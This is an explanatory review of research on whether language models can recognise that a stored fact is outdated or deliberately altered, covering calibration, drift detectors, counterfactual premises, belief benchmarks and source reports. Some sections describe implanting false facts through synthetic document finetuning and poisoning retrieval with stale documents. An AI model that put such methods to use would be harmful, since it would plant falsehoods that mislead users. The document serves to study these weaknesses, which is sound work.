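# Whether language models can tell that a fact they hold is out of date or has been altered

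## How a model holds a fact and how the fact can become wrong

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Because developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, a trained model can answer many questions about the world without looking anything up, such as who governs a state, who wrote a book, or how hot the oven should be for a cake. Researchers call what a model can recall this way its parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters.

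Some of the facts a model holds are wrong, either because the world changed after training ended, as when an official leaves office, or because someone deliberately put a falsehood into the model. A user would like the model to notice the error and say so. A model's statement about the condition of its own knowledge is called a self-report. Researchers need different experiments to test whether anything inside the model marks a fact as unsound and whether the model can put that into words, and the answers can differ.

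### How training leaves facts in the weights

Most parametric knowledge comes from pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the word that really followed would have had a higher probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write down the quantity that this process reduces, called the loss. In words it is

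loss = the average, over training texts x, of −log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the text. Text is all that the formula contains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, points out that no statement in pretraining carries a true or false label and that the model sees only examples of fluent language. The formula has no place for a date or a source either. A web page may of course state its date, and a model may learn to use the date where it helps to predict the words nearby. But a model that predicted the text just as well with no trace of when or where each claim appeared would have exactly the same loss. And where many pages repeat a mistake, learning the mistake lowers the loss.

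Facts get into a model's weights because training text often contains words that the model can predict well only if it knows a particular fact. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies this process in small models trained on invented biographies. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. In a sentence that begins "James Frida Zhu is a native of", a model can use grammar and general statistics to narrow the next word to a list of likely cities, but it needs a stored link between that name and Shanghai to do better. The models quickly learned which attribute values were common overall, then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. They began to link the right values to the right names only after this period.

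Recall then works roughly like a table lookup. Attention layers move information between word positions, and an early one gathers the pieces of the person's name at its last word. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, act as the table, with the name as the key and facts about the person as the contents. A late attention layer picks out the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

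Zucchet and colleagues tested each person's facts in wordings that the model had never seen used for that person, so it could not answer by reciting a memorized sentence. They accordingly define knowledge as information that the model holds separately from the form in which it arrived. This separation makes a stored fact useful, because the model can use it to answer a question however the user phrases it. It also means that the model can lose a dateline, a byline or a phrase like "as of this spring" when it learns the fact.

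In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained matched pairs of models, one on the original text and one on a version in which placeholders replaced the names of people, places and organisations. The replacement missed about one name in eight, but the models trained on placeholders still answered factual questions at close to chance when they had no passage to consult. Given a passage that contained the answer, they did somewhat better than the models trained on the original text, scoring 30.6% against 25.9% on one standard set of questions in the largest run. Parametric knowledge therefore seems to depend mainly on names, and a model can lack most of that knowledge and still answer questions from a passage.

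Researchers usually measure what a model knows with closed-book question answering, in which the model gets only the question. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named the test and used it to study whether models with more parameters store more knowledge. Later work suggests that they do. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that larger versions of a small open model recalled more, and that every version was more accurate on questions whose answers appeared in its training data. Closed-book accuracy measures only recall, which is producing a fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates this from recognition, which is judging a fact that someone else has stated, and shows that the two emerge at different points in training, so they need to be measured separately.

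A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. The weights then stay the same unless someone trains the model further, which can update it but can also damage facts it already holds. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their models on information about new individuals, the facts already in the feed-forward layers quickly degraded.

### Three cases

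A superseded fact was once true but no longer is. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. The model answered Wolf, who was governor in September 2022, the date they give for its training cutoff. The correct answer was Shapiro. Researchers call it drift when the true answer to a question now differs from the true answer at the cutoff. Drift depends on the question and the two dates, not on what the model has stored.

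An altered fact is a falsehood that someone deliberately put into the model. For example, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made models hold that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. An altered fact is an implanted fact if someone added it by further training the model on text that treats it as true. The main method is synthetic document finetuning, which uses thousands of machine-written documents. It is an edited fact if someone made a direct, targeted change to the weights to add it. The 450°F figure was never right, unlike the outdated fact that Wolf is governor, which was once true.

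A counterfactual prompt contains a false premise, but the model's stored knowledge is still correct. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France and still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris.

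The cases differ in what evidence of the error a model has. For the premise about Paris, both sides of the contradiction are available when the model answers. For the cake, 350°F appeared many times in the original training text, and some trace of it may survive alongside the new figure. For the governor, the training text may contain nothing that contradicts the answer, because the evidence against it appeared after the cutoff. Without outside help, a model can at most infer that the answer has probably changed, based on the kind of fact it is and the time that may have passed.

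Here, a model believes a claim if it answers questions and carries out tasks as if the claim were true, though these experiments don't settle whether models have beliefs as people do. For example, a model that believes the altered cake fact answers 450°F when asked for the temperature and writes 450 into the code when asked to program a smart oven. Slocum and colleagues set a higher bar for what they call belief depth, also requiring the claim to hold up under challenge and to look like a true claim in the model's internal representations. It seems better to leave those two requirements out of the definition, because we want to test whether an altered fact meets them.

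### Confidence is not validity

A model's confidence, the probability it puts on its answer, might warn that a fact is wrong. Confidence carries some information because pretraining pushes models towards calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why pretraining has this effect. Suppose we take all the texts that the model rates above some threshold and multiply their probabilities by a common factor. If some factor other than one would lower the loss, then training has missed an easy improvement, which a sufficiently flexible model would already have learned. So at the end of pretraining, the total probability that the model gives to those texts should roughly match their share of the training distribution.

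That distribution is made of text from before the cutoff. Up to late 2022, text about the governor of Pennsylvania overwhelmingly named Wolf, so the loss rewards a model for putting nearly all its probability on Wolf. Low confidence mostly marks facts that were rare in training, not facts that have gone out of date. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model should get arbitrary facts wrong at least about as often as such facts occur exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. But heads of government are among the most frequently mentioned people, both in office and afterward, so a model will probably still be confident about one who has since been replaced.

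Elbadry and colleagues tested whether eleven detectors could pick out questions whose answers had drifted. Eight were measures taken from a model's outputs, and three were published methods that examine a model's internals for signs of truth or uncertainty. They ran the test on six instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow requests) of at most 9 billion parameters. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly drawn drifted fact a higher score than a randomly drawn fact that has not drifted; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Averaged over the models, all eleven scored between 0.49 and 0.56. On some facts that have changed again since the cutoff, the models named an office-holder who had left even before it, and they gave 31% of these answers with more certainty than the median correct answer. The models are small by current standards, but the reason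 the detectors failed does not obviously depend on size.

Research on whether models can judge their own answers goes back at least to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Working at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, they found that the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They then had a model answer an open question, showed it its own answer, and measured the probability it assigned to "true" rather than "false". This also worked, especially when the prompt included solved examples. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

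Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions, but only 0.606 on a story-completion task that was not part of this training. A model could score well by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test for this, they took two models with the same design but different pretraining data and looked only at questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average predicted chance of being correct was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 41% and 48%. The predictions therefore partly reflected which questions each particular model could answer, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

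The same paper states that its analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say. This limit matters more for superseded facts than for the paper's own subject. Humans said for years that Wolf was governor, so a model with that fact firmly in its weights would probably rate its own answer as true.

Newer work has moved away from asking models how sure they are. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Ackerman (2025) argues that models have absorbed so much human writing about introspection that a convincing answer may only imitate it. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states, and psychologists test animals for it without words, for instance by letting them decline a trial. In the Delegate Game, which adapts this method, a model first sees how a teammate performed on a set of questions (fifty in Ackerman's study), then decides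 whether to answer each new question or hand it over. A model with access to its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

Most of the recent models did so to some degree. Ackerman correlated the decision to answer with whether the model had got the question right beforehand, after removing the influence of surface features such as topic and length. The highest correlation across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The best model came close to 0.5 when Ackerman used a finer measure of its earlier uncertainty instead of whether it had been right. Surface features often predicted the decision at least as well, and they misled the models. Several models passed on questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its stronger member.

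In the companion Second Chance Game, the model learns that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing what that answer was, and has to choose another. To succeed, it must work out what it would have said. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Two question sets allowed a check for simpler strategies, and Ackerman could rule these out on both sets for only three models, all from OpenAI. Newer models tended to do better in both games, and the most recent one tested dates from August 2025, so these effects may well have grown since. The reliance on surface cues carries over to invalid knowledge, although the answer key doesn't change in either game. The Delegate Game rewards a sense of whether an answer will match that key, and the Second Chance Game rewards a sense of which answer the model would give.

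### What an informative self-report needs

If a model flags some of its facts as invalid, the flags are useful only if they correctly separate the invalid facts from the valid ones. They must also depend on the state of that particular model rather than on a general guess about which facts tend to change.

An experiment cannot show that a model's self-reports work if it measures only how often the model flags altered facts. It must also measure how often the model flags valid ones. Suppose a model holds 1,000 facts, of which 10% are altered, and it flags 60% of the altered facts and 10% of the valid ones. That makes 60 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so 40% of the flags are correct. Most flags are still wrong, but this is better than the 10% expected from picking facts at random. If the model instead flags 60% of both groups, it catches just as many altered facts but raises 540 false alarms.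 Only 10% of its flags are then correct, which is no better than picking at random. In general, a flag multiplies the odds that a fact is altered by the flagging rate for altered facts divided by the rate for valid ones.

Models differ greatly in how readily they voice doubt. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time and the older o4-mini 1% of the time, though they answered correctly at almost the same rate, 22% and 24%. A model that hedges often will express doubt about many altered facts as well as many sound ones.

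General guesses are harder to rule out. Anyone can say that heads of government change and boiling points do not, with no access to any model's weights. Elbadry and colleagues worked out how far this sort of reasoning goes. They scored each fact by

s = 1 − exp(−ρ × t)

where ρ is the number of times per year that the answer had changed before the cutoff and t is the number of years since. An office that used to change hands every four years gets a score of about 0.39 two years after the cutoff. On the facts with at least one earlier change, 92% of the questions, this score detected drift with an AUROC of 0.709. It uses nothing from inside a model, and it beat every confidence-based method they tried. A model whose self-reports did equally well might be doing no more than this.

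One way to tell the difference is to keep the question fixed and vary the model. Elbadry and colleagues gave identical prompts to two models, one with a cutoff before a change of office-holder and one with a cutoff after it. The fact is out of date for the first model and current for the second, so a response that depends only on the question should be the same in both. A difference could still arise merely because each model has some idea of its own cutoff, which is a coarser kind of self-knowledge. For altered facts, the natural comparison is between the altered model and an untouched copy.

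Another way is to make the general guess impossible. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained models on the diaries of invented people, each with a random number of entries from one to eight, and asked for all of a given person's entries in order. The models could not infer the number of entries from the person's name. Small models produced a more or less random number of entries, while larger ones with enough training data tended to stop after the right number. This is good evidence that a model's output can depend on how much it has stored. The diaries contained nothing false or outdated, though, so the result leaves open whether a model can tell which of its stored entries are.

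### Linear probes and AUROC

If a model's words are unreliable, a researcher can examine its internals directly. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each word position. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from that list. It multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results to get a single score, which might be high for "drifted" and low for "not drifted". The researcher sets the probe's weights using labeled examples, without changing the model, and then tests the probe on new examples.

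A probe can succeed for the wrong reason because it finds whatever separates the labels. Elbadry and colleagues kept all questions about the same office together, in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe could not rely on memorising which offices had changed hands. They also restricted the main test to questions about years after each model's cutoff. Most of the drifted questions were about those years, so with earlier years included, a probe could have scored well by reading the year in the prompt.

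AUROC is the usual measure for probes, and it applies to any detector, including a model's self-reports. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered fact higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counted as half. In the worked example, the model that flags 60% of altered facts and 10% of sound ones has an AUROC of 0.75, and the model that flags 60% of both has 0.5. If altered facts made up 1% of the total instead of 10%, the first model's AUROC would still be 0.75, but only about 6% of its flags would be right. How far to trust a single flag therefore depends on how common invalid facts are, as well as on how well the detector separates the two groups.

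AUROC also does not measure whether a detector's scores are accurate as probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues trained their 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic. It separated the problems it could solve from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.928, but its stated probabilities were poor. Their average squared error was 0.194, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and it fell to 0.042 when the training included arithmetic.

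A high probe score shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the hidden state. But the researcher chose the property and supplied the labels, and the model may not use that information when it answers.

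## Experiments that put a false premise in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a false statement is to write it in the prompt as a counterfactual premise, without changing the model's weights. Experiments with such premises show how well a model can keep a statement separate from its stored knowledge. They show much less about whether it can recognize that a stored fact might be wrong, because in almost all of them the stored fact is correct and the prompt is wrong. A model could get a perfect score even if it treated every stored fact as correct and set those facts aside only when instructed to.

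### Three requests that look alike

A user might ask where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy. The user hasn't claimed that Paris is in Italy, so the model should answer "Italy" and has nothing to correct. The supposition applies only to that question. If the user then asks where Paris really is, the answer is France.

A user might instead paste in a travel guide that puts Paris in Italy and ask where the Eiffel Tower is. The guide's claim is now weak evidence, which the model should weigh against what it has stored. It should answer France and mention that the guide is wrong. A guide that names an unfamiliar mayor of Paris deserves more trust, because mayors change and the guide may be newer than the model's training text.

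Suppose the user writes, "I believe that Paris is in Italy." This is evidence about what the user believes. If the user then asks the model where they believe Paris is, the answer is Italy, but if they ask where Paris is, the answer is France. A correction is welcome in either case, as long as the model also answers the question.

A model can get the supposition wrong in several ways. It can ignore the premise and answer France, because it has stored the tower's country so firmly. It can extend the premise too far, by moving Lyon to Italy as well or by still treating Paris as Italian after the user has dropped the idea. Or it can only reply that Paris is in France, which corrects a mistake the user never made. Researchers who record only whether an answer is right cannot tell ignoring the premise from rejecting it, because a one-word answer of "France" fits both. For the travel guide, "France"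 is the correct answer. A model that always goes along with the prompt, or never does, might therefore pass a test with only one kind of request without separating premise from knowledge.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether the form of a false claim affects how a model responds to it. They replaced the right answer in each of 3,462 facts with a wrong one of the same kind, then wrote each false claim in 19 forms, including a plain assertion, a supposition, an appeal to an authority and a report of what somebody's brother believes. After each version, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and whether the original fact was true. They counted only facts that the model got right without first seeing a false claim.

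Across 16 open models of up to 30 billion parameters, suppositions and appeals to authority swayed the models more than a random ranking of the forms of claim would predict. Reports of someone's belief swayed them less than it would predict, as did counterfactuals such as "if Berlin weren't Germany's capital, London would be France's". This order is roughly right, since a belief report, such as one about a brother's opinion, is weak evidence about the capital of France. But claims in the tone people use with small children also ranked among the most persuasive, even though tone isn't evidence.

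### Reasoning from the premise

In their main test, Yamin and colleagues used questions about cause and effect. Each prompt contains one causal link for the model to assume, followed by a yes-or-no question about a longer chain, so the model has to supply the other link from memory. They tested GPT-4o, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-5 in thinking mode on four kinds of premise. Guessing would score 50%.

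| The premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| repeats stored knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| adds something new | Rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| contradicts stored knowledge | Rain causes deserts to expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | close to 50% |
| has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain lead to flooding? | high, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

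Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often resort to stored knowledge alone, but they report accuracies without counting how often this happened. They say that when a premise contradicts a stored fact, the models' answers swing between the two. A score near 50% fits that description, because a model that always fell back on its stored knowledge would score close to zero where the premise reverses the right answer. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. A language model generated the chains of events, and it is debatable, for example, whether rain that spreads deserts would be good for cacti. The newest model tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so stronger models may do better.

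Finetuning (further training on examples of a task) helped only partly. After 160 worked examples, GPT-4o reached about 90% on premises that added something new but improved only slightly on premises that contradicted what it had stored. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, became worse at ignoring irrelevant premises.

To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented world in which each fact linked two entities through a relation. The models memorised the single facts and learned to chain two of them together, including in combinations they had not seen. The researchers then finetuned the models on questions with a counterfactual premise, split equally among three types. The premise could alter the first link of the chain, as when asking what language people would speak in Paris if Paris were in Spain. It could alter the second link, as in the question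 about the Eiffel Tower. It could also be irrelevant, as when the premise moves New York to Canada but the question is about the Eiffel Tower.

The model soon learned to repeat whatever entity the premise named. This always gives the right answer when the premise alters the second link, but it fails when the premise is irrelevant. The model never did well on irrelevant premises, although they made up a third of its finetuning examples and it had known the necessary facts beforehand. Yamin and colleagues count this as damage to stored knowledge, but whether the facts were lost or just no longer used cannot be determined from the scores. The damage came from this particular task, because a model that they finetuned to write out both links of an ordinary chain reached 100%.

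They also mixed the counterfactual questions into training from the start. Accuracy on even the hardest type approached 100%, and did so sooner when a special marker distinguished these questions from ordinary facts. So a small model can learn to suppose something without losing what it knows, and the difficulty seems to come from teaching this late and from a narrow set of examples. Supposing something is also different from believing whatever facts a prompt contains, which researchers can train a model to do too.

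Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, told models to solve logic problems from the premises alone and to disregard whether the statements were true. For example, a problem might give the premises "If all Siamese are cats, then all cats are Siamese" and "All Siamese are cats", then ask whether it follows that all cats are Siamese. It does, although the conclusion is false. Their benchmark, CounterLogic, contains 1,800 problems that apply nine rules of inference, balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between true and false conclusions.

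They gave this benchmark and five other sets of problems to eleven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy averaged 72% where the problem agreed with stored knowledge and 58% where it did not. The difference was largest, at 27 percentage points, on a set of syllogisms. Adding steps to an argument hardly changed the difference, but it varied greatly with the rule of inference. Models did well on "if A then B; A; therefore B", but the difference exceeded 30 points on some rules that involve negation, such as "A or B; not A; therefore B". The comparison between models covers valid arguments, so the typical error was to reject a valid argument because its conclusion is untrue. Psychologists call the same tendency in people belief bias.

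Joishy and colleagues then had the models judge whether a conclusion was believable before working through the logic. This halved the difference to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The models could evidently detect and report a conflict between a statement and their stored knowledge, and doing so made that knowledge easier to set aside. This is fairly close to a self-report, but the model only has to compare a sentence in the prompt with a fact in its weights, using the stored fact as the standard. If the stored fact were out of date, the model would flag the true sentence as unbelievable.

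Unlike the experiments above, *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model drops a premise once it no longer applies. Small open models answered a mathematics problem or a question about a short program, answered it again with something changed, and then answered it a third time with the change undone. The third answer should match the first. On grade-school arithmetic, most of the models got the original question right more often than they returned to their first answer, even though that answer was still in view to copy. When the models had to retry until the two answers matched, they took about four attempts on average. However, most changes to a word problem don't contradict anything a model has stored about the world, so these results show more about whether models stop applying a premise when they should than about how they handle one that conflicts with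 what they know.

### When a user states a false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Each task puts true and false statements from ten domains into a fixed template. One template is "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", where the right answer depends on whether p is true. Another is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where the right answer is always yes. Other tasks attribute the belief to James or Mary, or ask about nested knowledge, such as whether James knows that Mary knows something.

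When users stated a belief, models confirmed that the users held it 92.1% of the time if the belief was true but only 54.4% of the time if it was false. For example, if a user said they believed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model might deny that they believed it. Accuracy on false beliefs was 80.7% when the prompt attributed them to James or Mary instead of the user.

The journal version covers 24 models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a Nature Asia press release about the article, models released from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For older models the figure was 38.6%. The newer models improved much more on other people's beliefs, where the drop in accuracy shrank from 15.5% to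 1.6%.

The newer models also verified true statements (91.1%) and false ones (91.5%) about equally well. They could therefore usually recognise a falsehood, and they had no trouble attributing a false belief to Mary, so it seems unlikely that they lacked the concept. Something about the first-person question led them to answer differently.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for the reason by repeating the first-person task with ten open models, including the Qwen 3.5 family from 2026. They also tried adding a reminder that the task was to answer a question about the user's belief, not to check facts. The table shows how often each model correctly answered yes.

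| Model | True belief | False belief | False belief, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
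| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

The gap persists in some newer models and has almost closed in others. Model size explains this pattern better than release date does, since the newest family has the widest gaps. The apparent exception, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one word. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, and they limited each response to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for the long reasoning that current models often do. The size of the gap in the best systems of late 2026 is therefore unknown.

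The reminder worked for every model, which suggests that they had misread the task. Their written reasoning also suggests this. In a sample of 9,000 responses, 43% checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. One response from Gemma 3 12B listed the historical errors in a statement about the First Crusade and, because of those errors, answered no when asked whether the user believed the statement. Telling models that they must check facts lowered their scores.

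The gap between true and false beliefs also depended on the verb. Averaged over the ten models, it was 28 points for "I believe" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt" it reversed, to 14 points in favour of false claims. Models acknowledged a false belief much less often when the user claimed to be 100% confident of it than when the user claimed 80%.

KaBLE has a weakness here, because people rarely ask others what they themselves believe. A listener might well take "Do I believe that?" as an odd way of asking whether the belief is right. The benchmark shows models correcting a claim when the question was about something else, but it is weaker evidence that they confuse belief with fact. Such corrections can do real harm if, for example, a therapist's assistant has to record what a patient thinks.

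The tendency to correct users is more troublesome when the model is wrong. Suzgun and colleagues observed that models also had difficulty with statements about newly emerging facts, relying on outdated knowledge instead of acknowledging the user's belief. A model whose information is two years old may therefore confidently correct a user who has read this morning's news. KaBLE's scoring does not capture this problem because the statements it labels false really are false.

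### Documents that used to be right

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, partly to make up for outdated knowledge in the model. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the documents are wrong in *RECALL* (2023). They had ChatGPT write passages about historical events and scientific terms, then alter the detail that answered a question. Four open models, of 6 to 13 billion parameters, had to choose between the right answer and the altered one. On event questions that the models had answered correctly without a passage, the altered passage led them to the wrong answer 81% to 85% of the time. For scientific terms, the range was 56% to 69%.

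These figures probably overstate how much knowledge the passages overrode. Unaided, the models got only 59% to 63% of the two-option event questions right. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew only about a fifth to a quarter of the answers, and most of the correct answers they gave up were lucky guesses. A model that knows nothing about an event has good reason to go along with the passage.

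In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) used real changes instead of invented errors. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the accepted answer had reversed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each case came with one document supporting the old answer and another supporting the new one. Ahmed and colleagues counted an answer as overridden only if the model was right without any document and wrong after seeing the document supporting the old answer.

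On medical questions, when the prompt simply presented the old document and its year, the document overrode 30% of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5 7B. Adding an instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Only the first two rates measure a failure to weigh evidence, because a model that follows a document on instruction is doing what the user asked, as it would be if asked to suppose that Paris is in Italy. The model could still warn the user by stating whether its answer came from the prompt or from parametric knowledge, but testing this would take a different experiment.

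GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly unaided, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The paper reports the medical figure alongside results from prompts that ordered the model to follow the document, so the same caution applies, and the figure may reflect obedience as much as misplaced trust. Under that order, the override rate for four open models ranged from 17% to 91% across the four fields. The rate was lowest for software questions, and larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

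Ahmed and colleagues also ran a test in which the old document was sometimes the right one to follow. They kept the document and the question identical and changed only the supposed current date, so that the guidance was still in force in one version and had lapsed in the other. Llama 3.1 70B switched from the old answer to the new one in 7 of 50 cases, and Qwen2.5 72B in 6. When the prompt included a sentence on when the guidance stopped applying, they switched in 47 and 50 cases. That sentence left these large models with little more to do than compare two dates, whereas without it they had to recall that the guidance had changed and roughly when, which they rarely did.

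Asking models whether a document was out of date did not solve the problem. Given a medical document, its date and the current date, a Llama model labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones. The label therefore multiplies the odds that a document is outdated by only about 2.2. A Qwen model mostly answered that it was uncertain. Models also sometimes followed a document even though, when asked directly, they had labelled it superseded or uncertain.

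In one condition, the stored fact was more likely to be wrong than the document. All twelve models in the medical test did well on reversals settled for years and worse on recent ones, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 61%. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the up-to-date document, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong without it. But the prompt again told the models to follow the document. Under that instruction, Llama 3.1 70B gave up 58 of its 64 correct answers when given an outdated document and all 23 of its wrong answers when given a current one. The corrections therefore do not show that the models recognized their stored facts as outdated, since a model that accepts nearly any document when told to will give up a correct fact almost as readily as an outdated one.

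## Asking a model whether its answer came from the prompt or from memory

A model may give an outdated answer because of an old document in the prompt or because of old training data, and the answer may read the same either way. A user can ask the model which it was. The reply is a source report, a statement of whether the answer came from the prompt or from the model's parametric knowledge.

A model's report of whether its answer came from the prompt or from memory is easier to test than any other self-report about where a fact came from, because the experimenter writes the prompt. It is very hard to trace which web pages a model learned from when it learned that Paris is the capital of France. But an experimenter knows whether the prompt mentioned this, and can delete the sentence, make it false or replace it with one about snow. If the prompt names Tokyo as the capital and the model answers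 "Tokyo", the answer came from the prompt. If the prompt is about snow and the model answers "Paris", the answer came from memory. The source is unclear only when the prompt names Paris and the model answers "Paris".

### Re-reading, judging or using a trace

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families, with material built from 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to say whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. In the main experiments, the instructions were to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge.

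A model could correctly report whether its answer came from the prompt or from memory in three ways. It could check whether the answer is in the document. It could compare the answer with what it has stored and conclude that an answer that doesn't match must have come from the prompt. Or it could use a trace left by its own processing as it answered. An outsider with the same document and knowledge could use the first two methods, so only the trace would give the model evidence about how it actually produced the answer.

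Afendulev and colleagues edited the model's key-value cache to separate these possibilities. Besides the hidden state, each layer computes two lists of numbers at each word position, a key and a value, and stores them in this cache. When the model writes a new word, the keys determine how much it draws on each earlier position, and the values are the information it draws. A position's key and value depend on all the text before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" leaves different numbers in the cache after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow. The researchers overwrote parts of the cache after the model had answered and before it saw the question about the source, leaving the words of the original question and answer unchanged. All the documents for a given fact had the same length, so the positions lined up.

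| Edit made after the answer | Source reports that changed, in each of the four models |
|---|---|
| Remove a false document that the model had followed | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the model's answer | 0% |
| Copy in the question and answer states from a run with the other source report | 100% |
| Copy in those states from a run with the same kind of document | 0% |

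The models could quote the replacement document in every case, so they had access to it. Yet a model that had answered "Tokyo" still named the document as its source when the document now concerned the capital of Canada. Looking back at the document therefore can't fully explain the model's report. The copying experiments show that comparing the answer with stored knowledge can't fully explain it either. They used pairs of runs that both answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one with an irrelevant or neutral sentence. When the second run received the first run's question and answer states, it reported the document as its source. Copying changed neither the answer nor the stored knowledge, so comparing them should have given the same result as before. The report therefore depends on a trace in the cache, although reading the document and recalling the fact may both help to form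 it.

The figures reach 0% and 100% partly because the researchers kept only runs in which the unedited model gave the expected answer and the expected report. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except that the smallest model qualified in only 81% to 82% of runs with an irrelevant document, mainly because it refused to answer. The models were therefore usually right about the source, but the setting was very easy, with dialogues of under 300 tokens and one wording of the source question. The paper does not claim that source reports are reliable in general. When the researchers repeated the copying experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports changed.

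### What the trace records

In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues looked for the trace in the cached numbers. At each layer, they computed

d = the average, over facts, of (values with a supporting document − values with an irrelevant document)

and then added or subtracted a multiple of d after the model had answered. They computed d on some kinds of fact and tested it on others. At three times its natural size, it changed at least 98.9% of reports, while random changes of the same size altered at most 1.1%. At its natural size, however, it changed only between 0% and 43%, depending on the model and the document, so this test alone leaves some doubt about whether models normally rely on d.

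In a further test that gives better evidence, the researchers copied the full question and answer states from one run to another, but left the components along d and a matching direction for the keys unchanged. The share of reports that changed fell from 100% to 1.1% in one model and to zero in the other. Copying only those components, without enlarging them, changed 97.9% and 100% of reports. As a control, the researchers copied the components along other directions that carried a similar amount of the difference between the runs, and this changed almost nothing.

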